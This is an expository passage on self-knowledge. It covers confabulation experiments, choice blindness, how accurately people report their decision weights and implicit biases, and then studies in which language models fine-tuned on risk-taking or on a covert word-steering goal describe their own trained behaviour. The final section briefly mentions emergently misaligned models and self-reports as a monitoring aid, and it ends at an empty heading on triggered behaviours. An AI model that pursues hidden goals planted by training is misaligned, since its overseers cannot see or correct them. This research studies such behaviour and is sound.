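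Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments cannot show how often people give wrong reasons for what they do in ordinary life. However, the two psychologists were no better than their participants at identifying the real causes. By their own account, most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did matter.

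### Outsiders guess the same causes

Participants who gave a false explanation might have looked inward and seen something indistinct, or they might not have looked inward at all. The error alone doesn't show which, so Nisbett and Wilson compared participants with people who had only heard the experiments described.

Bibb Latané and John Darley had already found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Participants insisted that the other witnesses had not affected them, however the researchers asked. People who only heard about the experiments also expected other witnesses to make no difference. With the word pairs, too, outsiders' guesses about which cues would work resembled participants' reports about which had worked, and both were slightly worse than useless as guides to the real effects.

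Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made the fullest comparison in the job-application experiment. The applicant was a woman who wanted to be a crisis counselor. The researchers varied five details: whether her file described her as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants explained four ratings of her, including one for intelligence. The table gives correlations across the five details.

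| Rating | Participants' reports and the true effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants agreed closely with outsiders on all four ratings, but their reports were accurate only for intelligence. Most people know that good grades are a reason to think someone intelligent and that spilling coffee is not. It is less obvious that people tend to rate someone more favorably if they expect to meet her.

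Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants and outsiders had both used the same theories about what causes what. Some are explicit rules, such as the rule that drivers stop when the light turns red. Others are assumptions that people absorb from their culture or form on the spot by noticing that a cause resembles its effect. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and used private information only to check that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

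On this account, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and few other causes seem plausible. It predicts that they will do badly with causes such as the order of the options, another person's tone of voice, or something that didn't happen, and that they will miss small causes of large effects. Insomniacs whom Nisbett interviewed blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked an overheated room or a cigarette before bed.

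The agreement between participants and outsiders is strong evidence of a shared source, but the correlations with the true effects are less certain because each rests on only five details. Each participant also read only one version of the file, so the researchers could not tell how a detail had affected her individually and instead compared the average report with the average effect. If spilled coffee made some readers like the applicant more and others less, each reader could have reported her own reaction correctly, but the averages would not have shown it.

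### Objections to the argument

In an early reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the experiments used unsuitable statistical tests. They reanalyzed the job-application data and found evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. They recommended asking when people have such access, rather than whether they have it at all.

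Peter White argued in 1980 that people report more accurately when they remember the events they are explaining, as we would expect if they relied on more than general theories. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reports a reanalysis of White's data and a revised experiment with 51 undergraduates, neither of which supported his claim.

Ben Newell and David Shanks reexamined the stocking study in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). A shopper might inspect the pairs from left to right and prefer each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. Because the pairs are identical, she ends up with the last. Position affected her choice only by setting the order in which she looked, and at each step she compared quality. If she says position played no part in her decision, she is describing her reasoning correctly. Nisbett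 and Wilson had already suggested that a habit of shopping around might produce the effect. But the shopper would still be wrong if she said that the last pair had a better weave.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, makes a related distinction between a mental process and its causes. It argues that skeptics have confused the two, and have also treated reasoning and recollection after the event as introspection. On this view, a shopper could be fully aware of comparing and deciding without knowing what caused her decision. Nisbett and Wilson would accept much of this. They said that people know better than any observer what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and denied only that people can observe how these things produce a judgment. But someone who wants to know whether surnames affect a loan officer's decisions is asking about causes, which the officer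 may not know even if she is aware of having weighed the application.

### Reasons for choices that people had not made

By the late 1980s, the comparison between participants and observers had stalled. White concluded that refining it further would be "an empty methodological exercise", because nobody could say exactly how introspection should affect accuracy. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), who recount this history in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, wanted explanations that were certainly false so that they could compare them with ordinary ones.

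A year earlier, in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they had introduced a way to get such examples. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. In 3 of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph. The 120 participants objected at once to only 13% of these swaps, and they detected no more than 26% even when later reports of noticing something were counted. They missed swaps between faces that looked quite different as often as swaps between similar ones. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

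Most participants then explained the choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fit only the original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a woman who wasn't smiling. Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged them to be as emotional, detailed and confident as the others.

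The 2006 experiment gave much the same result, with 80 new participants detecting 27.5% of the swaps. One person explained a swapped face by saying "I like big eyes", and another said that the woman resembled a good friend. Johansson and colleagues compared 163 explanations of swapped faces with 228 ordinary ones, counting types of words and using a computer analysis of meaning, and found very few differences.

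A listener therefore cannot recognize a false explanation by how it sounds. Participants may have explained even their real choices by looking at the face in their hand and listing whatever was attractive about it, so that their explanations had little to do with why they chose it. But people praise most faces in the same few terms, so true and invented reasons would sound alike anyway.

It is also unclear whether the participants were fooled. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how likable faces looked on a ten-point scale. The researchers later showed them some of their ratings raised or lowered by three points. People did not object to nearly 41% of the false ratings. When the researchers then admitted the deception and asked for the original ratings, people gave the false one in only 3% of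 cases. Most of those who had failed to object had not adopted the false rating as their own.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people sometimes notice that their choice has been swapped but don't say so. Forty-one people chose between color photographs on a computer, which swapped 8 of their choices. They reported 56% of the swaps. Afterward the researchers showed them all the pairs and asked which ones the computer had swapped. They correctly identified about 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and wrongly picked less than one unswapped pair each on average. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they did not report. Ten people never reported a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing the picture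 shown on the screen.

Those eight knew that the picture was not their choice and went along with what the experiment seemed to require, so they were not confabulating in the sense used here. Some participants in the original studies may have done the same, because objecting would have meant accusing the experimenter of a trick.

The evidence for silent noticing is weaker for faces. When Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with black-and-white portraits and 23 new people, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time, and each wrongly picked out about two pairs that hadn't been swapped. Their pupils again widened at the swaps, including those they neither mentioned nor later identified. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign of surprise, but other researchers have attributed a similar result to mental effort without awareness. Grassi and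 colleagues also caution that their results may not fully apply to experiments with a live conjuring trick. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic involving food, reports that the illusion works better in person with an experimenter than on a screen, and describes a version in which supermarket shoppers tasted jam from jars with a compartment at each end.

Choice blindness is good evidence that people can give a fluent reason for almost any choice they believe, or pretend to believe, they made. It is weaker evidence about how often they do so in daily life, where nobody switches the option they chose for another.

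### A hundred choices and nine attributes

Nisbett and Wilson knew of one group of studies in which people explained their judgments more accurately. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers judged many patients or stocks, and then said how much weight they had given each test score or financial indicator. The weights they reported matched their judgments at least to some extent. Nisbett and Wilson thought these professionals were remembering what they had been trained to do. To test this, they recommended asking such professionals for their weights before showing them any cases, or asking what weights a typical colleague would use.

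Morris and colleagues revived this kind of study in 2025 with ordinary people and personal preferences. Across five studies, 723 people made choices and 421 acted as observers. In two of the studies, participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, people chose between real movies and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later.

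Earlier studies had assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts. A person might decide by a single attribute, treat every attribute she cares about as equally important, or note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Full weighing, these shortcuts and their combinations give six possible methods. They fitted all six to each person's choices and found that only 40% of people had used the full method. As a check, they ran the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods and weights they knew, and it usually recovered both.

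Participants then said how much each attribute had mattered and which shortcuts they had used. The table gives the average correlation between stated and fitted weights. The figures for observers are approximate.

| Choices | Choosers | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, with the same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Homes, with new pairs for each person | 0.86 | not tested |
| Movies | 0.57 | 0.32 |

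About half of the people who chose homes had relied on a single attribute, so they could score perfectly by naming it. Excluding such people lowered the three averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People described their methods less accurately. Between 35% and 47% were right about all three shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

These paid observers had more information than the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, and the choosers got no bonus for accuracy. Even so, the choosers' stated weights explained about twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did for homes, and about five times as much for movies. The choosers were also more likely to identify the whole method correctly. Since the observers had watched every choice, the choosers must have known something the observers could not infer from the choices.

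That knowledge may not have come from introspection. A woman who already knows that she hates small homes could report that size mattered a lot to her choices without having observed herself weighing it. Morris and colleagues reasoned that if choosers relied on such personal theories, observers of a similar background should have guessed better, and choosers with more experience of renting or movies should have reported better. They found neither. These checks make the alternative less likely but do not rule it out, since a person can know that she hates small homes without having rented many. Nisbett and Wilson's control would be more direct, but Morris and colleagues asked for the weights only after the choices. Researchers who later used this design on language models also asked before training.

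The home-rental result surprised specialists. The researchers described the study to 147 decision scientists who had not heard of it. The scientists' average prediction for the correlation was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were further off than graduate students, with an average prediction of 0.32. The experts were much more accurate about the shortcuts. They predicted that 36% of people would describe all three correctly, and almost exactly that share did.

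Participants' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues gave them many other tests, including questionnaires about how well they understood themselves, but none reliably predicted who would be accurate. People who believe they have good insight into their decisions may therefore be no better than others at explaining them.

Results were less encouraging for school choice. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), people chose among imaginary high schools that differed in seven ways, such as graduation rate and average test score, then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each. Across four studies, the average correlations between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. The stated weights would have led to a different choice in about one decision in six in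 the best study and one in five in the worst.

These correlations measure something slightly different from those of Morris and colleagues, who compared the nine weights within each person. Someone can do fairly well on that measure by knowing what most people care about. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and tested whether the people who gave it more weight also said they did. General knowledge about schools helps little on this test, because it would lead everyone to give the same answer. Cash and Oppenheimer's weights were probably also less exact, since each person in their first study made only 14 choices. Using simulated choosers, they estimated that perfect self-knowledge in that study would have produced a correlation of 0.79. They observed 0.52, so people knew a good deal about their own priorities but clearly not everything.

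### Why the results differ

In the studies by Morris and colleagues, people could read the causes they would later have to report. These were nine named attributes, each a sensible reason for preferring one home to another, and the final questions listed them again. The shopper with the stockings had no such list. She was not trying to judge position, and the idea that it could matter struck her as absurd. She also made only one choice, whereas Morris's participants made a hundred and so had more chances to notice what they kept looking for.

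Nisbett and Wilson's account can explain much of the accuracy that Morris and colleagues found, because it implies that people are good at reporting noticeable and plausible causes. It less easily explains why choosers did better than observers who had seen every choice. However, Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know their own intentions and their own unusual reactions. If a person decides to look for a large home and then does so, she knows her intention, and that intention is a cause of her choices. In such cases, knowing what one had in mind is close to knowing why one acted, so the two accounts nearly agree.

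The newer results do not show that people would notice a disguised influence. Morris and colleagues shuffled which home appeared on which side, but never asked participants whether the side had affected them. A person who slightly favored the right-hand home could have described her nine weights perfectly and still been as unaware of that preference as the shoppers were. Morris and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by adding subtle visual cues of a kind that can shift people's choices, then testing whether participants can report the shift. Accurate reports would be hard to explain by participants' general theories about their choices, since few people have a theory about such cues.

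The loan officer can therefore probably say how much weight she gives to income and savings, which are listed on the application form and which any lender would consider. She probably cannot say whether she is harsher on the last file in the pile. Surnames fall between these cases because they are printed on the form like income, but she would not regard them as a reason and might not want to admit their influence even if she suspected it.

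## Are people unaware of their implicit biases?

The loan officer's lean toward certain surnames is what psychologists call an implicit bias. If "implicit" means unconscious, then by definition she cannot report it. Greenwald and Banaji (1995), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, came close to using the word this way. They defined an implicit attitude as a trace of past experience that affects a person's judgments but that the person has not identified, or has misidentified, through introspection. They modeled the idea on memory research, which found that people who have casually seen a list of words are later more likely to complete word fragments with those words, even when they remember the list poorly.

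Many researchers now use "implicit" more cautiously. In a later review, Greenwald and Lai (2020) take it to mean only that researchers measured an attitude indirectly. A questionnaire measures an attitude directly by asking people about it, while an indirect measure infers the attitude from another task, such as sorting words quickly. This definition leaves open whether people are aware of their implicit biases, so researchers have to find out.

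Gawronski (2019) traces the confusion to two lines of research. One studied evaluations that come to mind automatically. The other grew out of the memory experiments and produced the most widely used indirect measure, the Implicit Association Test.

### How the Implicit Association Test works

The test measures whether people sort things faster when certain categories share a key. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) describes a version about George W. Bush and Al Gore, the main candidates in the 2000 US presidential election. Pictures and words appear one at a time, and the participant sorts each by pressing a left or right key.

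| Block | Items | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Bush | Gore |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | Pleasant words and Bush | Unpleasant words and Gore |
| 4 | 40 | Pleasant words and Bush | Unpleasant words and Gore |
| 5 | 20 | Gore | Bush |
| 6 | 20 | Pleasant words and Gore | Unpleasant words and Bush |
| 7 | 40 | Pleasant words and Gore | Unpleasant words and Bush |

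Someone who likes Bush should find blocks 3 and 4 easier than blocks 6 and 7, where Bush shares a key with unpleasant words. Practice with one pairing tends to interfere with the other, so half the participants start with the Gore pairing.

To calculate a score, researchers discard responses that took more than ten seconds and exclude anyone who gave more than a tenth of their responses in under 0.3 seconds. They then average the response times in each of the four blocks that mix candidates and words. A wrong answer counts as the average time for correct answers in that block plus a penalty of 0.6 seconds. The score, called D, is

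D = ½ × [(M₆ − M₃) / S₃₆ + (M₇ − M₄) / S₄₇]

Here M₃ is the average time in block 3, and S₃₆ is the standard deviation of the person's times across blocks 3 and 6, which measures how much those times vary. Suppose a participant averages 750 milliseconds in block 3, 900 in block 6, 700 in block 4 and 820 in block 7, and both standard deviations are 300. Then D is the average of 150/300 = 0.5 and 120/300 = 0.4, or 0.45, which indicates a preference for Bush. Without dividing by the standard deviation, people who are slow at everything would tend to get extreme scores.

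The race version replaces the candidates with Black and White faces or names. Greenwald and Lai describe results from 732,881 people who took it online. On average, participants favored White people by 0.86 standard deviations on the test, but by only 0.31 on a questionnaire. One possible explanation for the gap is that many of them had a preference they did not know about.

### Why the test and the questionnaire disagree

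Researchers who thought that implicit attitudes were unconscious often pointed to the weak correlation between test scores and questionnaire answers. Greenwald and colleagues calculated this correlation for thousands of visitors to their website. They also estimated how high it would be if neither measure contained random error.

| Topic | Observed correlation | Estimate without random error |
|---|---|---|
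| Bush or Gore | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Black or White people | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Men with science, women with arts | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Young or old people | 0.17 | 0.23 |

People may know their politics but not their feelings about age, but a weak correlation can also arise when people are fully aware of their reactions. For example, a woman may notice a slight unease when she sees an old face, decide that it is no reason to like old people less, and truthfully answer that she likes old and young people equally. The website told visitors that many people who automatically prefer White people do not approve of discrimination and try not to act on the preference.

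Others may know about a preference and hide it, which would lower the correlation most for embarrassing topics. Of five meta-analyses that tested this, two found lower correlations for sensitive topics and three found no reliable difference. However, one of those three covered only attudes to stigmatized groups, so it could hardly have detected a difference.

The test and the questionnaire also measure reactions to different things. The questionnaire on age asked how warmly people felt toward "old people", and someone might answer with her grandparents in mind, while the test timed her responses to strangers' faces. Correlations between the two tend to be higher when the questionnaire asks people to compare the same two groups as the test.

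Random error lowers the correlation further. When people take the test twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.50. Two measures should correlate at no more than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, that limit is √(0.50 × 0.80), or about 0.63, even if everyone knows and honestly reports the attitude that the test measures. But error explains only part of the low correlation, since removing the random error within a single session raises the correlation for age only from 0.17 to 0.23.

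None of this shows that people are aware of their automatic reactions. Even the high correlation for the election doesn't, since a voter can know that she supports Bush without noticing how she reacts to his picture. To find out, researchers need to ask people about these reactions specifically.

### Asking people to predict their own scores

Adam Hahn and colleagues did this in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014). They explained how the test works and gave participants two practice tests on unrelated topics. The participants then predicted their results on five more tests, which compared Black, Latino and Asian people with White people, celebrities with regular people, and children with adults. The researchers correlated each participant's five predictions with their scores. The median correlation was 0.65, according to *Awareness and Calibration*, a later study of such predictions.

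The result has held up well. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 exact replications and estimated an average correlation of 0.56, higher in laboratories (0.61) than online (0.37). The original researchers or their close collaborators ran those replications, but others have obtained similar results. Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes*, found that people could also predict their results on two other indirect measures.

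Goedderz (2023) notes that people who correctly predicted the pattern of their results also systematically underestimated them, so a high correlation between predictions and results does not mean that the predictions were the right size. People are often surprised by their results, which is understandable if they expected a slight preference and the test showed a strong one.

A person might also predict the pattern from knowing which preferences are strongest in her society, without noticing any reaction of her own. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) examined this possibility with five tests of gender stereotypes. It compared how well a participant's scores matched her own predictions, those of a randomly chosen participant, and the typical pattern of results. Shared knowledge accounted for part of the accuracy, but participants' own predictions matched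 their scores significantly better.

Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi tested a much wider range of topics in *Awareness of implicit attitudes* (2023). People predicted their own scores far more accurately than observers who knew only demographic facts such as their age and sex. However, the predictions were more closely related to people's questionnaire answers than to their test scores. A woman who knows she enjoys being around children can infer that she will probably be faster at sorting children with pleasant words, and she may be right without having sensed any automatic reaction. Morris and Kurdi concluded that both inference and introspection probably contributed.

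Researchers cannot easily tell whether people sense their implicit biases about familiar groups or infer them from what they already know. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, therefore created new attitudes in the laboratory and made the implicit and explicit ones conflict. For example, a participant might say she likes a stranger while her response times indicate dislike. She should predict a negative score on the response-time test if she can sense her automatic reaction, and a positive one if she infers it from her stated opinion.

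Across four studies with 4,448 participants, people's predictions were either unrelated to their scores or accurate only when their implicit and explicit attitudes agreed. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reports eight experiments of this kind, with 6,794 participants. On average, predictions moved in the direction of people's stated opinions, against their implicit attitudes. Among individuals, predictions were related to scores when a person's two attitudes pointed the same way (standardized coefficient 0.35), but hardly at all when the attitudes pointed in opposite directions (0.06).

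These results are the best evidence that people infer their scores. They are weaker evidence about old, strong biases. The experimenters had created the attitudes only a few minutes earlier, and they shifted implicit attitudes much less than explicit ones, so participants' reactions may have been too faint to notice. Someone who has felt uneasy around a certain group for thirty years has had many more opportunities to notice that feeling.

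### Awareness of a bias, its origin and its effect

To predict their test scores, people need at most to be aware that they have a bias. In *Are "Implicit" Attitudes Unconscious?* (2006), Bertram Gawronski, Wilhelm Hofmann and Christopher Wilbur distinguished this from being aware of where the bias came from and how it affects other judgments and behavior. They found no good evidence that people were unaware of the attitudes themselves. The later studies in which people predicted their scores mostly support this conclusion, but the experiments with newly created attitudes do not.

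People often don't know where their implicit attitudes came from, but this is as true of the attitudes they state openly. The students in the busing experiment, for example, did not realize that a group discussion had changed their minds. A man can know that he distrusts people with a certain accent without knowing whether he learned this from his parents, from films or from one bad experience.

Most researchers assume that the associations come largely from culture. Greenwald and Lai describe a study of 95 topics, with over 100,000 participants, in which Brian Nosek and Jeffrey Hansen asked people what "most people" and "the culture you live in" thought. Participants' own stated attitudes predicted their scores on the test, but their answers to these questions did not. Nosek and Hansen still regarded culture as the most plausible source of the associations and suggested that people cannot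 introspect on associations they have acquired from it.

Awareness of a bias's effect matters most for the loan officer, and it is the hardest to study. Holroyd (2014) distinguishes being unaware of an association from being unaware that it is influencing a particular decision, and notes that the second may be difficult or impossible to measure in practice. Suppose the officer approves 62 of every 100 applicants with familiar surnames and 60 of every 100 equally qualified applicants with other surnames. She might notice slight reassurance whenever she reads a familiar name. But the feeling would change only about two decisions in a hundred, and she couldn't identify which two without knowing what she would have decided if the name had been different.

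Gawronski, Hofmann and Wilbur thought there was better evidence that people are unaware of how implicit attitudes affect their behavior than that they are unaware of the attitudes themselves. This evidence is still indirect. Greenwald and Lai knew of no study that had tested whether managers, judges, doctors or police officers can sense a bias while it might be influencing their decisions. They also describe a meta-analysis by Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), which found that test scores were related to behavior about as strongly in studies where participants knew their behavior involved discrimination as in studies where they did not. Participants may have failed to notice the bias affecting their behavior, or they may have noticed it and been unable or unwilling to correct for it.

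Participants in the job-application experiment often misjudged what had influenced their ratings, so people may plausibly be unaware of their implicit biases too. People are probably not much better at detecting the influence of a surname. But race and sex are well-known sources of bias, so people who wonder whether either affected their judgment may sometimes correctly suspect that it did, by reasoning as an outsider would.

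### How well do the tests predict behavior?

All this research assumes that the test measures something that affects how people treat one another. Psychologists have argued for years about whether it does, partly because successive meta-analyses produced smaller correlations between test scores and behavior.

Greenwald and others (2009) found an average correlation of 0.27 between implicit bias scores and behavior. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, examined only bias between racial and ethnic groups and found 0.14. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues found 0.10 across 253 samples with more than 36,000 people, which means that scores account for about 1% of the variation in behavior. Greenwald and Lai caution that the relationship may not have weakened over time, because the later analyses left out subjects such as politics and consumer choice,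 where correlations tend to be higher, and earlier researchers may have been less willing to publish null results. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues also found that studies regularly ignored measurement error, which makes real relationships look weaker.

Supporters and skeptics eventually ran a study together. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) tested 2,114 White Americans with several indirect measures and questionnaires, and used laboratory tasks to measure discrimination. Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had worked on the skeptical analysis of 2013, were among its authors. After the researchers allowed for measurement error, the questionnaires explained about 45% of the variation in discrimination, and the indirect measures explained about another 2.5%.

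The researchers acknowledge that these figures can support both optimistic and pessimistic views. A small effect can matter when it affects thousands of decisions, such as a bank's lending decisions. But the questionnaires performed far better, even though they measured only what people were willing to say about themselves. This suggests that participants could and did report much of the prejudice behind discrimination in these tasks. That may be less true in workplaces, where people have more reason to conceal or control their prejudice, and the researchers agree that such settings should be studied next.

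Some critics even question what the test measures. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) points out that different indirect measures of the same attitude often agree poorly. It also argues that, after accounting for measurement error and the quirks of each method, a single attitude often explains test scores and questionnaire answers as well as two separate attitudes do. If so, the test may be a noisier way of measuring what people already report. Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, argues that researchers answered the main technical objections long ago and that none of them is fatal. Greenwald and Lai, who view the test much more favorably than its critics do, still say that it is not reliable enough to diagnose individuals.

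The test's weakness undermines both the argument that people are unaware of their implicit biases and the argument that they are aware of them. Someone may mispredict her score because it varies randomly, not because she is unaware of a bias. Even if she predicts it correctly, she may not know how she treats loan applicants, since the test only measures how she performs on a sorting task. To settle whether people can report the biases that affect their decisions, researchers would have to compare people's reports with what they actually decide, as Morris and colleagues did for rental homes, and include an attribute that people would rather not admit to using.

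### What people fail to report

The claim that people cannot report their implicit biases is too strong, but ordinary questions may still fail to reveal those biases. In *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski had people predict how they would respond to pictures of minority groups on future tests. Making the predictions brought people's stated preferences closer to their test scores and made them more willing to acknowledge that they were racially biased. They may have begun to notice reactions they usually ignored. The exercise may also have suggested that they were expected to be biased, although this alone would not explain why their answers matched their individual scores more closely.

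Goedderz proposes that automatic reactions of this kind are preconscious, meaning that people can become aware of them by paying attention but usually don't. On this view, a person can sincerely deny a bias and then report it after someone tells her what to attend to. The experiments with newly created attitudes suggest that paying attention does not always help, and that people often rely instead on what they already believe about themselves.

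If a colleague asks the loan officer whether she favors certain surnames, she may honestly say no. If the colleague reads her a list of names and asks how each one makes her feel, she may realize that some are more reassuring than others, though she will probably underestimate the difference. Neither question would enable her to say which loans she approved last month but would have rejected under another name. Nor could she tell from her feelings how often names affected her decisions, though the bank could estimate this by comparing her decisions on otherwise similar files.

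## Can language models describe behavior that fine-tuning gave them?

The bank can only estimate how surnames affect the loan officer's decisions, because nobody gave her the preference on purpose. Researchers can instead deliberately train a behavior into a language model, then ask the model about it in a new conversation. In the best-known experiments, the training data contained examples of the behavior but no description of it. If reporting a tendency depends on having learned it in words, these models should have been bad at reporting theirs.

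### A taste for risk

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a few hundred questions with two options, such as a certain $50 or a 50% chance of $100. The answer was always the letter of the riskier option in one version of the training data and the letter of the safer option in the other. The researchers kept words such as "risk" and "safe" out of the questions. After training, they asked the models for one word describing their behavior related to risk tolerance.

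| Model | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| Trained to take risks | Bold (54%), aggressive (23%), reckless (20%) |
| Trained to avoid risks | Cautious (100%) |
| Not fine-tuned | Balanced (34%), cautious (29%), calculated (11%) |

Because this question mentions risk, the models only had to say whether they seek or avoid it. The researchers also asked a vaguer question about the models' attitude when choosing between two options. The models trained to take risks answered "bold" 52% of the time, compared with 3% for the original GPT-4o. Another 39% of their answers were "decisive", which was also the original model's most common answer.

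One test required the models to use the information instead of stating it. The researchers told the models that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked something unrelated, such as why blueberries are blue. The models trained to take risks chose German more often than those trained to avoid them. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results on all but one of the seven kinds of question.

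Betley and colleagues compared models' self-ratings with their behavior by having them choose between random pairs of lotteries and rate their own attitude to risk from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). The table gives results for models trained on each example once.

| Model | Average probability of choosing the riskier lottery | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 56% | 3 |
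| Trained to take risks, 32 examples | 98% | 57 |
| Trained to take risks, 128 examples | 95% | 21 |
| Trained to avoid risks, 32 examples | 10% | 2 |
| Trained to avoid risks, 128 examples | 12% | 3 |

Training on just 32 examples changed both the behavior and the self-ratings of the risk-taking models. These models took the riskier lottery almost every time but rated themselves only 21 or 57. They got the direction right but understated the size, as people did when they predicted their results on the Implicit Association Test. The cautious models' low self-ratings appear to match their behavior, but GPT-4o gave itself the same low rating before training, when it chose the riskier lottery about half the time. Only the cautious models' one-word answers suggest that training changed how they described themselves.

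The self-ratings also reflected differences between models that had seen the same examples. The researchers varied how strongly each example adjusted the parameters, so some models ended up more extreme than others. Within the two groups, self-ratings and behavior correlated at 0.45 and 0.67. These figures are imprecise because there were so few models, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.74.

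Betley and colleagues trained other models to prefer small immediate rewards to larger delayed ones, or to choose whichever option contained more apples. Models reported their impatience clearly. Their reports about apples were weaker, even though they were trained on the apple data ten times instead of three. "Take more apples" is as simple a rule as "take more risks", so simplicity alone does not explain the difference. It may be because GPT-4o's pretraining text describes many people as bold or impatient but hardly anyone as always choosing more apples. Fine-tuning may work best when it can attach a familiar description to the model.

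### A secret word

The same researchers trained GPT-4o in a more complicated behavior, playing a game called Make Me Say. One player secretly tries to get the other to say a particular word without saying it first. If the word is "ring", the player might bring up jewelry and then Saturn. The training data consisted of conversations in which this player had won, each cut off just before the other player said the word. The data contained neither the word nor the rules.

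Ten models trained with the word "bark" could pick it out of a list of 100 words with more than 90% accuracy. But a model that has learned to keep talking about trees and dogs might favor "bark" on any list without being able to report its goal, so the researchers also asked about the goal itself, for example by having the models choose the best of five descriptions of it. The models did worse on these questions but still clearly better than the original GPT-4o. When the researchers asked for a short program to estimate whether a message came from someone talking to the model, about 60% of the programs contained "bark".

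### Does the model describe itself or everyone?

Some of what looked like self-knowledge in Betley and colleagues' risk-taking models may have been a general shift in how the models talked about risk. When asked "How risk-seeking is my friend Lucy?", they tended to describe Lucy as risk-seeking too, though less strongly than they described themselves.

The researchers doubled the training data by adding the same questions about six other people, such as Scarlett Johansson, with the answers that the original GPT-4o gave for those people. The models then almost stopped describing others as risk-seeking, including people who were not in the added data, such as Freddie Mercury, but they still described themselves as risk-seeking nearly as strongly as before. A model can therefore learn that a tendency is its own, but nothing in the original training data distinguished the model from anyone else.

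In another experiment, the models learned about themselves and an invented character at the same time. The secret word might be "bark" in ordinary conversations and "ring" when the model was told to play a character called Quanta-Lingua. When asked whether they or Quanta-Lingua steered conversations toward a given word, the models gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.82.

The researchers then replaced the wrong option with a tempting false name, such as "RingBot" for the word "ring". The models gave the correct answer a probability of 0.40 when it was Quanta-Lingua, but only 0.18 when it was "you". The original GPT-4o gave 0.01 in both cases. Betley and colleagues suggest that models learn new facts about others more easily than about themselves, perhaps because earlier training has given them a fixed self-description. If models reported their behavior by observing themselves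 directly, one might expect the opposite.

Researchers disagree about what such reports require. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk experiment as evidence that models use privileged access to their own internals. Plunkett and colleagues allow that training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself risk-seeking. The model would then describe itself accurately without drawing on whatever makes it take risks.

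*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rated themselves more harmful after fine-tuning made them harmful, and less harmful after further training corrected them. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia and weaker in models trained on code. Such ratings could help developers monitor a model during training. However, they fit both explanations, because each round of training could have changed the self-description along with the behavior.

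### A behavior with a trigger

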